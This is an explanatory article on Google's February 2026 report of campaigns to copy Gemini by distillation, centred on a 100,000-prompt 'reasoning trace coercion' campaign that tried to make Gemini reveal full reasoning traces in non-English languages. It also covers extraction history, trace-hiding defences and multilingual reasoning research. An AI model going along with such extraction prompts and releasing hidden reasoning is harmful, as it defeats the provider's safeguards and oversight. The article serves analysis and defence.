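# The attempts to clone Google's Gemini through its answers, reported in February 2026

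## What is distillation, and when do companies call it an attack?

On 12 February 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that companies and researchers around the world had tried to copy the abilities of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, by systematically questioning it and collecting the answers. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts.

Google calls such attempts "distillation attacks". Distillation itself is a common way to train AI models. A developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher, which is usually a strong model.

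Gemini is a large language model, a program that answers a piece of text (the prompt) by producing one token after another. A token is a short chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Google keeps Gemini on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The customer never gets the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Stealing the weights would require breaking into Google's systems, but someone who only wants a model that behaves like Gemini in some respects can open an account and ask it questions.

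How useful a teacher model's answers are depends on how developers train the student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet. Post-training refines the model, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries problems itself and receives a reward when it succeeds. A teacher's answers suit supervised fine-tuning best because they are ready-made examples, and are less useful in reinforcement learning because the student must make its own attempts.

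Many recent models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. This text, called the reasoning trace, is valuable to a student model because it includes the steps that led to the teacher's answer. Google used to show Gemini's traces but now typically gives users a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, guesses that fear of distillation was the likely reason for the change.

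### From a question to a changed student

Suppose a travel company wants a small, cheap model that can answer questions about timetables, and has permission to use a larger one as the teacher. The company's software sends the teacher the prompt "How long is a journey that leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05?" The reply is that 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours and 25 minutes remain, so the journey takes 2 hours and 25 minutes.

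The software stores the question and answer together as a training pair, which is one line of a file. In one of the formats that Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes, the line has two fields, "prompt" and "completion".

Now the student reads the question and works through the stored answer. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token the teacher actually wrote. Say that after "2 hours and" the student gives "25" a probability of only 0.10. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 2.3. The program then adjusts the student's weights slightly in whatever direction makes the penalty smaller. If the probability has risen to 0.60 after some rounds, the penalty has dropped to about 0.5. For a whole answer the penalties add up:

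$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer. Nothing in the teacher changes.

Training on one pair does little, except perhaps make the student memorise a journey time, but training on many varied pairs can change how it handles timetables it has never seen. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, the documentation for a product that trains a smaller Gemini model on a larger one, recommends at least 1,000 examples for a noticeable improvement and gives 50,000 as the maximum.

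### The strict method, and why an API gets in its way

The procedure above is distillation in today's loose sense, but the original technique requires more. The models that learned best were too large and slow to serve to many users, so Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, looked for a way to transfer what a large model had learned to a small one. Their 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators.

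Hinton and colleagues started from the observation that a trained classifier gives some probability to every label, and that the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. An image of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student model learns nothing about these resemblances from the label "BMW" alone, but it does learn them when it has to match the teacher's full list of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.

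There is a difficulty, which is that a confident teacher's probabilities for wrong labels are so close to zero that they barely affect training. The remedy is a setting called temperature, $T$. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

In an invented example, the scores are 10 for BMW, 2 for garbage truck and −3 for carrot. At the usual temperature of 1, these become probabilities of over 99.9%, about 0.03% and about 0.0002%. At a temperature of 5, they become roughly 78%, 16% and 6%, so the two smaller probabilities are large enough for the student to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature and goes back to 1 when it is in use.

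In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting, the network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

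In a language model, the labels are the tokens of its vocabulary, so strict distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in the text. An API normally returns only the text, which contains one chosen token per position. In the timetable example, the stored answer shows that the teacher wrote "25", but not how close it came to writing something else. For this reason, Interconnects says that the technical form of distillation is not possible through such APIs, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now do with them. Researchers mostly use the loose sense anyway. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes distillation as harvesting large volumes of responses through an API and fine-tuning a model on them.

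The owner of a model doesn't have this restriction. According to *Gemini 2.5*, newfacade's personal notes on Google's technical report for that generation of models, Google trains Gemini models of "Flash" size and below on the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher, keeping only the most likely tokens at each position to save storage. Hinton and colleagues found that such probabilities, or "soft targets", carry so much information per example that a student can often train on far less data. An outsider with an API account gets much less information from each example, and probably needs more examples.

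### Where "model extraction" comes from

Google also calls a distillation attack "model extraction", a term older than today's chatbots. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used it for an attack in which someone duplicates a model they can query but can't see inside. The targets were small models that sorted inputs into categories. The services that hosted them, including those of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, returned precise confidence values as well as answers.

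For some models this made copying a matter of school algebra. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability $p$. Reversing the conversion gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta$$

so every query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $\beta$. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ random queries will very probably settle them all. Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service, with complete agreement between copy and original. (They had trained the victim models themselves, in their own accounts.)

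Withholding the confidence values, the obvious defence, did not prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues still obtained copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs, though some of these attacks took up to 100 times as many queries.

The old term fits language models only loosely. Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy that agreed with the original almost everywhere, and they sometimes recovered its exact parameters. A student model trained on Gemini's text does not acquire Gemini's weights and may have a quite different design. Google's report describes the attempts more narrowly, as efforts to "clone" select capabilities.

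### What a developer can do with a teacher's output

Imitating answers is only part of distillation. A CNAS paper about Chinese developers lists four uses of it, none specific to those developers.

The most familiar use is to create new training data. Internet text is finite, so a developer asks the teacher to invent scenarios and tasks, and trains the student on the results. The second use is to collect the teacher's reasoning traces, which providers guard most closely. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on.

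A teacher can also clean data that the developer already has, by picking out duplicates, junk and subtle reasoning errors. The student may then never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, which makes it hard to say where distillation stops. In an example from Lambert, a developer uses an OpenAI GPT model to make training data for a small program that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the program over many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the output. Lambert leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT, but anyone writing a rule against distillation would have to decide.

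The remaining use is grading. In reinforcement learning, a strong model can judge whether the student's attempt deserves a reward. CNAS points out that judging whether a student has moved an entire codebase into another programming language, with every feature intact, takes far more ability than checking "1 + 2 = 3". Lambert doubts that this use matters much in practice, because grading by a model is messy and the strongest models cost too much to run at the scale needed.

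### A standard method, with and without permission

Developers routinely do all of this openly. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models. The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3 partly on other models' outputs.

Google also helps customers distill models. Its Gemini Distillation Service, open to approved customers in early access, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the student. The customer supplies only the questions. The service trains the student on the teacher's answers and its "raw thoughts", which Google hides from ordinary users. Google Cloud also charges customers for distilling GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, into smaller open models through a separate product.

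Google's report says that distillation has legitimate uses, so the company must be objecting to how the technique was used. According to the report, distilling Gemini without permission breaks Google's terms of service. Unauthorised distillation is a neutral name for training a model on another model's outputs when the provider forbids it. Google also calls this theft, but whether it is theft is a separate question.

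The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, prefers the term "adversarial distillation" in its *Issue Brief* (2026) and associates it with covert access and malicious actors. CNAS uses the same term, but only for extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, he answered "Partly". Under CNAS's definition, this domestic case is not adversarial distillation, whether or not it broke OpenAI's terms.

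In May 2026, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term". He agrees that some Chinese labs get round the limits of APIs to obtain material that the provider never meant to release, and he wants it stopped, but he would call that jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its provider's restrictions) or abuse. He worries about people who know the word "distillation" only from the headlines. He notes that "open source" and "open weight" once meant different things, but outside a small circle people now call both "open models". If legislators come to think of distillation as a crime, he expects this to hurt academics and small companies, which depend on the method and on the open Chinese models that it helped to produce.

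The companies and agencies can reply that they object to the misuse of distillation, not to the method. Google makes this distinction in its report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accuses three Chinese labs of attacks in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, likewise call distillation legitimate and useful in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six Chinese companies of abusing it.

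Lambert quotes Anthropic's disclaimer but complains that it explains illicit distillation without mentioning the jailbreaking, hacking or false identities that often go with it. That is a little harsh, since Anthropic's preceding paragraph mentions some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But Lambert's prediction is about people who don't read past the title, and they won't see the disclaimer.

His own terms have a gap, however, because Google's definition of model extraction begins with legitimate access. A company could open an account in its own name, ask Gemini ordinary questions, and train a competing model on the answers. Google's terms would forbid this even if the company never jailbroke anything or saw a hidden trace.

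## What did Google report in February 2026?

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) regularly publishes a review of how hackers, propagandists and criminals use AI. The edition of 12 February 2026 mainly covers the last quarter of 2025, and most of it is about people misusing Gemini, for example to write phishing emails. The part about people trying to copy Gemini is well under a thousand words long. It has one case study, the campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and GTIG presents the results in a three-row table.

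### More attempts, but no count

GTIG and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, saw attempts to extract Gemini's abilities increase over the previous year. GTIG calls the attempts frequent but gives no number for 2025 or any earlier year, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. It is also unclear what GTIG counts as one attempt, since a single campaign can involve 100,000 prompts. Google says it keeps developing its detection techniques, so some of the increase may come from detecting a larger share of the attempts.

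GTIG said the attempts came from private companies all over the world and from researchers who wanted to clone Gemini's "proprietary logic". It named no company, university or country. "Researchers" could mean a doctoral student testing whether extraction works or a team building a rival product.

Google published a short companion post the same day, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*. It leaves out the researchers, mentioning only private companies, and calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage". That phrase is strong, because GTIG defines extraction as starting with legitimate access.

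GTIG also reports that during 2025 it observed no direct attacks on leading AI models by the groups it tracks as advanced persistent threats (APTs) or as information operations. An APT is a skilled hacking group that pursues its targets over a long period, usually for a government. Information operations are covert propaganda campaigns.

This finding covers only groups that Google tracks and attacks that Google noticed. An AI company that copied Gemini with its government's approval would probably count as a private company here. A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Gemini among the models that the six accused Chinese companies distilled. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation, which is compatible with GTIG's finding.

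### What the state-backed groups were doing

Some news outlets nevertheless reported that Google had blamed hostile states for the copying. Shein (2026), in *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*, wrote that Google tied the activity to actors in countries including North Korea, Russia and China. ARY News' *Hackers flooding Gemini AI with prompts to copy model capabilities* (2026) named the same three countries. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* first attributes model extraction to APTs, but a few paragraphs later correctly attributes it to companies and researchers "rather than APTs".

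The mistake probably comes from the summary at the top of GTIG's report, where a paragraph about government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia comes straight after the one about extraction. GTIG describes these groups using Gemini for other purposes. UNC2970, a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters, used it to research defence and cybersecurity companies, including job roles and salaries. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to devise a persona that the target might respond to. APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security expert and had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in particular American targets. GTIG also lists Russia among the countries whose propagandists used Gemini to help produce political satire and other material.

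These groups wanted Gemini's help with a task, and nothing in GTIG's account suggests that they were saving the answers to train a model. The same is true of the criminals in the report. The sellers of Xanthorox, a hacking toolkit, advertised it as a custom AI running on their own machines, but GTIG found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. GTIG says that such groups struggle to develop their own models. Distillation requires the skill and hardware to train a model, which may be one reason GTIG found companies and researchers behind the extraction attempts.

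Google didn't name any country as the source of the extraction attempts, so correcting the press reports doesn't rule out involvement from China, Russia or North Korea. A private company in any of the three could have been among those responsible.

### Warnings to other companies

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told NBC News that Google would be "the canary in the coal mine" for many more incidents. He was thinking of businesses that build their own AI systems and train them on sensitive data, according to Android Authority's account of the interview in *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026). Tangermann repeats the remark in *Google Says People Are Copying Its AI Without Its Permission*, an article for Futurism, and complains that Google was vague about the culprits.

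One of Hultquist's examples was a model trained on 100 years of secret trading strategies, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Google says attackers hit Gemini with 100,000 prompts*. In theory, someone could extract part of that knowledge by questioning the model persistently. If an investment firm let its clients ask such a model what to buy and sell, each recommendation would slightly reflect the strategies. A student model trained on enough of these recommendations might start to make similar ones, even if its owner had never seen the firm's records.

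The investment firm example goes further than anything in GTIG's case study. Someone who copies Gemini gains some general ability, such as reasoning through problems in another language, while the firm would lose the specific knowledge its business depends on. The example is also slightly at odds with GTIG's assurance that extraction does not typically threaten the confidentiality of AI services. GTIG is referring to average users, and it is right that a distiller doesn't get to read their conversations. But the investment firm would surely feel that something confidential had got out.

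Six days after the report, Hultquist (2026) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for security managers, that the attacks were for now concentrated on the "frontier labs", the developers of the most advanced models. Hultquist expected them to spread as other organisations opened their models to customers and the public, though neither the newsletter nor the report describes a case outside the frontier labs. Hultquist advised any organisation offering a model as a service to watch its API for signs of extraction. Google has a commercial interest in this advice, since the web page with GTIG's report invites readers to book a demo of its threat intelligence product.

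Hultquist's colleague Jamie Collier, GTIG's lead adviser in Europe, made a stronger claim. In a LinkedIn post quoted by ITPro, Collier wrote that the report marked a turning point and that the worry was now "industrial-scale extraction of the models themselves". Collier may be right about the scale, but the report doesn't establish it, because its only figure for extraction is the 100,000 prompts used in one campaign.

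GTIG also did not include distillation among the six developments it highlighted in the summary of its next tracker, in May 2026. This is only weak evidence that the attempts had slowed, because threat reports tend to lead with what is new, and in May that included a previously unknown software flaw that criminals had apparently found with the help of AI.

### The campaign of 100,000 prompts

In its case study, "Reasoning Trace Coercion", GTIG reported that attackers have tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning trace instead of the usual summary.

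GTIG published part of one instruction from the campaign, which required Gemini to think strictly in the main language of the user's message, so that a question in Korean would lead to reasoning in Korean. The published text starts with an ellipsis, which means GTIG cut something before it. The remaining text contains no request for Gemini to reveal anything, and a Korean speaker who wanted to follow the model's reasoning might write much the same. Google presumably called this "coercion" because of the part GTIG left out or the way the senders used the instruction.

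The first row of the table gives the scale as more than 100,000 prompts "identified". That number covers only the prompts that Google found and connected to one another, so the campaign may have been larger. GTIG does not explain how it connected them. An obvious way would be to look for a shared instruction about language, but that is a guess.

GTIG inferred the intent in the second row from the breadth of the questions, which it said "suggests" an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English across a wide variety of tasks. GTIG was right to hedge, because a company deciding whether to buy access to Gemini for its customers in several countries would also send varied questions in several languages, although 100,000 would be a lot for that purpose.

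GTIG gives the outcome in the last row: Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and lowered its risk, "protecting internal reasoning traces". This is a claim to have reduced the risk, not removed it, and it covers only the traces. Someone who asked for the full reasoning and didn't get it may still have received an ordinary answer with a summary of the reasoning. Both can serve as training data, though they are less valuable than the full reasoning. GTIG does not say whether Gemini refused the prompts or answered them as usual.

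It is also unclear what happened to the senders' accounts. Android Authority lists blocking accounts among Google's responses to the campaign, but Google's companion post mentions disabled accounts only in connection with the report as a whole. Nearly all the report's entries on state-backed groups end with the same sentence about Google disabling the assets associated with the activity, but the case study does not include it. Google may have closed the accounts without mentioning it, or kept them open for a while to see what the senders would do next. GTIG warns that extraction can lead to takedowns and legal action, but it reports no lawsuit.

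### Recognised "in real time"

It is unclear from the table how the attack reached more than 100,000 prompts if Google's systems recognised it in real time.

The speed of the campaign could explain it. Software that sends 100 prompts per second, spread over many accounts, gets through 100,000 in less than 17 minutes, and even an alert provider might need that long to react. At one prompt per second, 100,000 prompts take almost 28 hours, and spread over a year they come to about 274 a day. GTIG doesn't say how long the campaign lasted, so any of these rates is possible.

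"Real time" could also describe how Google handled each prompt. An automatic filter might check every prompt on arrival and withhold the reasoning trace without closing the account. The sender would carry on, perhaps without noticing, and the number of prompts would keep rising even though the protection worked every time. Google says elsewhere in the report that its real-time defences can make answers less useful for training a student model, so it would have less reason to cut off someone copying Gemini at once.

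Google may instead have noticed the campaign partway through and only then tightened its protections. Attack of the Fanboy, drawing on NBC's reporting, says Google detected the campaign and made adjustments before it could "fully succeed". This is consistent with a discovery partway through, but it is a second-hand paraphrase, and the inference depends heavily on the word "fully". Google's analysts might then have searched their records for earlier prompts of the same kind and added them to the total. If so, some of the 100,000 prompts reached Gemini before anyone at Google knew about the campaign.

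The difference affects what the senders got. If a filter caught every prompt, perhaps no full trace left Google's servers. If Google discovered the campaign partway through, only Gemini's ordinary protections, such as summarising traces, applied to the earlier prompts, and some of those prompts may have worked. GTIG wrote only of lowering the risk, which fits the second version slightly better, since a company whose filter had caught everything would probably have said so. But security teams are often careful with absolute claims, so this is weak evidence. The safest reading is that Google reacted while the campaign was running, at a point it has not disclosed.

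### What Google left out

GTIG does not say how long the campaign lasted, when it took place, or which version of Gemini the senders questioned. Its report concentrates on the last quarter of 2025, but its claims about extraction cover the entire year, so the campaign could have taken place at any time in 2025. The version matters because Google sells larger and smaller models, and a small model's answers would be less useful to a rival.

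GTIG also doesn't give the number of accounts. One account sending 100,000 prompts would suggest a customer who made little effort to hide, while thousands of accounts sending a few dozen each would suggest planning and probably some money. GTIG counts the prompts but not the tokens in Gemini's answers, which can run from a single word to several pages.

Google declined to name any suspects, Android Authority reports, and the case study doesn't specify whether a company or a group of researchers was behind this campaign. GTIG may know and prefer not to say, or it may have seen only accounts that it couldn't connect to anyone.

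GTIG describes someone collecting Gemini's answers, or trying to, and infers that they meant to train a model on them. It doesn't mention any model that shows signs of such training, so the campaign is evidence of an attempt to copy Gemini, but whether a copy exists remains unknown.

Google has understandable reasons for saying little. Explaining how it recognised the campaign would help future copiers avoid detection, and a mistaken public accusation could lead to a lawsuit. But companies can disclose more, as Anthropic did when it named the labs it accused and gave a figure for their fraudulent accounts.

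For now Google is the only source for this account. It holds the records of the prompts, and GTIG's report is the company's assessment of threats to its own product. Google benefits if the public sees distillation as theft and if customers believe Google can stop it. But GTIG also wrote that ordinary users are not typically at risk and that it had seen no state hacking group attack the models directly. A report written mainly to frighten people would probably have left these points out, which makes it easier to believe that the campaign took place and was roughly as large as GTIG says. The claim that Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces deserves more caution, because it makes Google look good and GTIG gives no evidence for it.

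The senders' purpose is even harder to check. GTIG doesn't say whether its analysts read all the prompts or a sample, which languages they found, or what kinds of tasks the questions covered. It published only one part of the prompts, the instruction about the language of Gemini's thinking.

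## Why did the campaign go after Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English?

The most likely reason is that good step-by-step reasoning in languages such as Japanese or French was hard to get elsewhere. Google published only its own reading of the senders' intent, so this explanation is inferred from research on how much a student model learns from a reasoning trace and on which languages models actually reason in.

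### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Suppose a competition problem has the answer 204. A student model trained on only the question and the number has just a token or two to predict. Nothing shows how the number was derived, so the easiest way for the student to reduce its error is to memorise it. A reasoning trace for the same problem may run to thousands of tokens, and the student has to predict every one. Training then corrects the student on each step of the method, such as setting up an equation or checking the result, rather than only on the final answer.

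The difference also matters after training, when the student model is used. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more calculation on a problem. A student trained only on answers learns to reply at once, without that extra calculation.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). They were testing a defence in which the provider rewrites its traces to spoil them for copiers, and wanted to know whether a copier could get around it by discarding the traces and training on the final answers. Their teacher was a small open model based on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They trained three smaller students on either the teacher's unaltered traces or its final answers, then gave them two mathematics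 tests, GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and MATH, which is harder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Student | GSM8K, after traces | GSM8K, after answers only | MATH, after traces | MATH, after answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

On the school problems, Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion weights, did eleven times as well after training on traces. On MATH the gap was narrower, and for the weakest student model it almost disappeared, perhaps because a very small model can't learn from the harder traces.

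These student models are much smaller than anything a rival of Google would build, and school mathematics favours training on traces because the problems divide neatly into steps. The comparison also leaves out untrained students, so it doesn't show whether training on answers alone had no effect or made the models worse by stopping them from writing out their working. Gemini's customers normally get more than a bare number, so the senders of the 100,000 prompts would have lost less by missing the full traces than the drop from 57.7% to 5.2% suggests.

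### What a thousand Gemini traces did

A public experiment had already shown that Gemini's reasoning traces were useful, at a time when Google still supplied them on request. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had an experimental model called Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They narrowed the collection to 1,000 by removing badly formatted examples and any question that either of two existing open models could solve. They then drew most of the final set from 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long traces.

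The student model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips and raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues raised it further to 56.7% by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work. They call this method budget forcing. With it, the model scored 59.6% on a set of PhD-level science questions, up from 49.0% before training.

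Gemini, the teacher, scored 60.0% on the AIME, or 18 of the 30 problems. The student solved 17, and a difference of one problem is too small to rank them. The student's improvement from 8 problems to 17 is harder to explain by luck.

An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues knowingly kept the rest because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. The student model still improved, which suggests that it learned to try an approach, notice a problem and go back, rather than learning the answers. The choice of questions also mattered. Training on a random 1,000 gave much worse results than training on the selected 1,000, while training on the full 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected set.

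*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) returns to the s1 experiment and offers one explanation for why so few examples had such a large effect. On this view, the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model, and the traces brought it out. If so, a model trained on a great deal of Korean text may need only a modest number of Korean traces to start reasoning in Korean, although the s1 experiment didn't test this.

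Gemini soon became less important as a teacher model. DeepSeek released R1 with its weights in January 2025, so anyone could run it and keep the full traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the next version of the student model, s1.1, used R1's traces in place of Gemini's. The same grader judged 63.0% of the new set correct. After R1's release, developers who wanted mathematical reasoning in English could get it free from R1 and had much less reason to extract it from Gemini.

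### How Google hid Gemini's traces

In the first months of Gemini's reasoning models, developers could read the models' full reasoning. *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, Google's documentation for the model whose outputs were used to train s1, explained how to have the API include the model's thoughts in its responses.

In early 2025, Google stopped sending Gemini's thoughts to developers' software. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Thoughts are missing (CoT not included anymore)*, one developer reported sending 100 queries without getting a single thought back. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the reasoning trace.) A Google employee replied, without giving a reason, that the team had decided to show thoughts only in Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. People could still read traces there one at a time, but software could no longer collect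 them in bulk.

On 20 May 2025, the day of its annual developer conference, I/O, Google also replaced the raw thoughts on the AI Studio website with summaries and added summaries to the API (Google, 2025). Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) presented the summaries in *Gemini API I/O updates* as a way "to help developers understand and debug model responses". This was an improvement for API customers, who had been getting no reasoning at all, but people who worked in AI Studio complained about losing the raw thoughts.

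Developers complained in a thread titled *Massive Regression*, whose opening post drew 107 likes. They had used the traces to find exactly where Gemini misread a request, so that they could reword it. Several valued the traces for their bluntness, because a trace might include a remark that the user was wrong, followed by a plan to answer politely. One user complained that the thinking often disappeared altogether in Chinese conversations. Another had cancelled a subscription, and a third now found DeepSeek's R1 more valuable than Gemini. VentureBeat considered the visible reasoning one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's key advantages over OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

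Another complaint was about billing. Customers pay for the reasoning by the token, and although the API reports how many tokens the thoughts took, customers can't check that number without the full text. This is still true for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. According to Google's documentation, the price covers the full thoughts, but the API outputs only a summary of them.

Google's fullest explanation came in a forum post by Logan Kilpatrick, whom Tech Issues Today describes as a product lead for AI Studio and the Gemini API. Kilpatrick wrote in *Massive Regression* that very few people who use the Gemini app read the thoughts, so summaries made the app better. He agreed that developers had good uses for the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. He expected that raw thoughts might become "a critical requirement" as models do more of their work while reasoning.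 Another Google employee conceded in the same thread that the summaries lacked the depth people needed for debugging. A product manager for the API wrote that teams sometimes have to "weigh a lot of pros and cons" but did not list any.

Copying doesn't come up in any of these statements, but one of the forum's users suggested that Google didn't want competitors to train their models on the traces. Lambert later made the same guess in Interconnects. It's a good guess, because Kilpatrick's argument about readers applies to the app but doesn't explain why the API had stopped returning thoughts to developers who asked for them.

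Google's documentation also describes "thought signatures", an encrypted form of Gemini's reasoning that the customer cannot read. The customer's software receives this and sends it back with the next request so that Gemini can continue its reasoning. Google would hardly need encryption just to keep the screen tidy, though it might also want to stop customers from tampering with the reasoning.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) that hiding a model's reasoning traces does not fully protect its reasoning ability from being copied.

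### Which language a model thinks in

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a model can reason in a different language from the question, or in several at once. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages within a single reasoning trace. According to its technical report of January 2025, DeepSeek addressed this with a "language consistency reward" that rises with the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. The reward made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the traces easier to read.

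Other developers want the same property. LG, the South Korean electronics group, trained its EXAONE-4.0 models for language consistency as well as for correctness and brevity, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. (Nothing connects LG to the campaign against Gemini.)

DeepSeek's remedy worked best for English and Chinese, the languages it had concentrated on. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated difficult mathematics and science questions into ten languages and told six open models which language to reason in. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, followed the instruction unevenly. When the question was in French and the instruction was to reason in French, about 97% of the traces on AIME problems were in English. With Japanese, 80% were in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. With Swahili, three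 quarters were in English. But with Russian and Bengali, the model nearly always reasoned in the requested language. The full-size R1 had the same problem with French.

Qi and colleagues then started each of the model's traces with a short sentence in the required language, which is easy to do with an open model. Averaged over all 11 languages, including English, the share of AIME traces in the required language rose from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. The same model's accuracy did not fall on easy school problems, so the loss seems to occur mainly on hard reasoning, where traces are most valuable. Training a smaller model on as few as 100 examples also made it use the required language more often, though its accuracy still fell.

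So in 2025 a developer could get Japanese traces from an open model only by forcing it to reason in Japanese, and the reasoning was then more often wrong. These models, though old by the standards of late 2026, are relevant here because GTIG's account of extraction covers 2025, when they were among the free alternatives.

A developer could instead let the student think in English, and there is some evidence for doing so if only accuracy matters. In one experiment in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models received ready-made reasoning traces, either in the original Swahili or Telugu or in English translation. They usually answered more accurately with the translation.

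But for a company with customers in Tokyo or Paris, readable reasoning matters as well as accuracy. Users can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it, as Qi and colleagues note. The complaints on Google's forum show how much some customers care about checking it, and those customers could at least read the language the traces were in.

### What the instruction could have yielded

If Gemini had obeyed the instruction that GTIG published and shown its full reasoning, each prompt would have yielded a question, a reasoning trace and an answer in the same language. A student model trained on many such examples learns to reason in Korean when the question is in Korean. If the traces were in English, it would learn to switch to English, because it imitates the language of its examples. DeepSeek's distilled models may have picked up their language habits this way. Qi and colleagues found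 that when these models departed from the required language, the language they used was almost always English or Chinese, and they suspect that the training data is the cause.

The instruction therefore reads like a specification for training data. DeepSeek's language reward serves much the same purpose, but a developer could achieve it by collecting suitable examples, without reinforcement learning. The instruction would have been of little use to the senders, though, if Gemini returned only summaries of its reasoning.

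Scarcity doesn't fully explain the choice, because a developer could have taken good English traces from an open model and had another model translate them. Translation adds a step and introduces errors, especially over thousands of tokens of notation and half-finished thoughts, but it doesn't violate any terms of service if the licences allow it. The senders must have thought Gemini's own reasoning in these languages was better, or at least less trouble. None of these studies of reasoning languages reports results for Gemini, so it isn't clear whether the senders were right.

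The senders may also never have made a deliberate choice about language. A company in Seoul or São Paulo might simply write its questions in the language its customers speak and want the reasoning to match. But GTIG described several target languages and a wide variety of tasks, which fits a developer with international ambitions somewhat better than a company serving one local market. Another possibility is that the senders expected Google's safeguards to be weaker outside English, though GTIG published nothing to support this.

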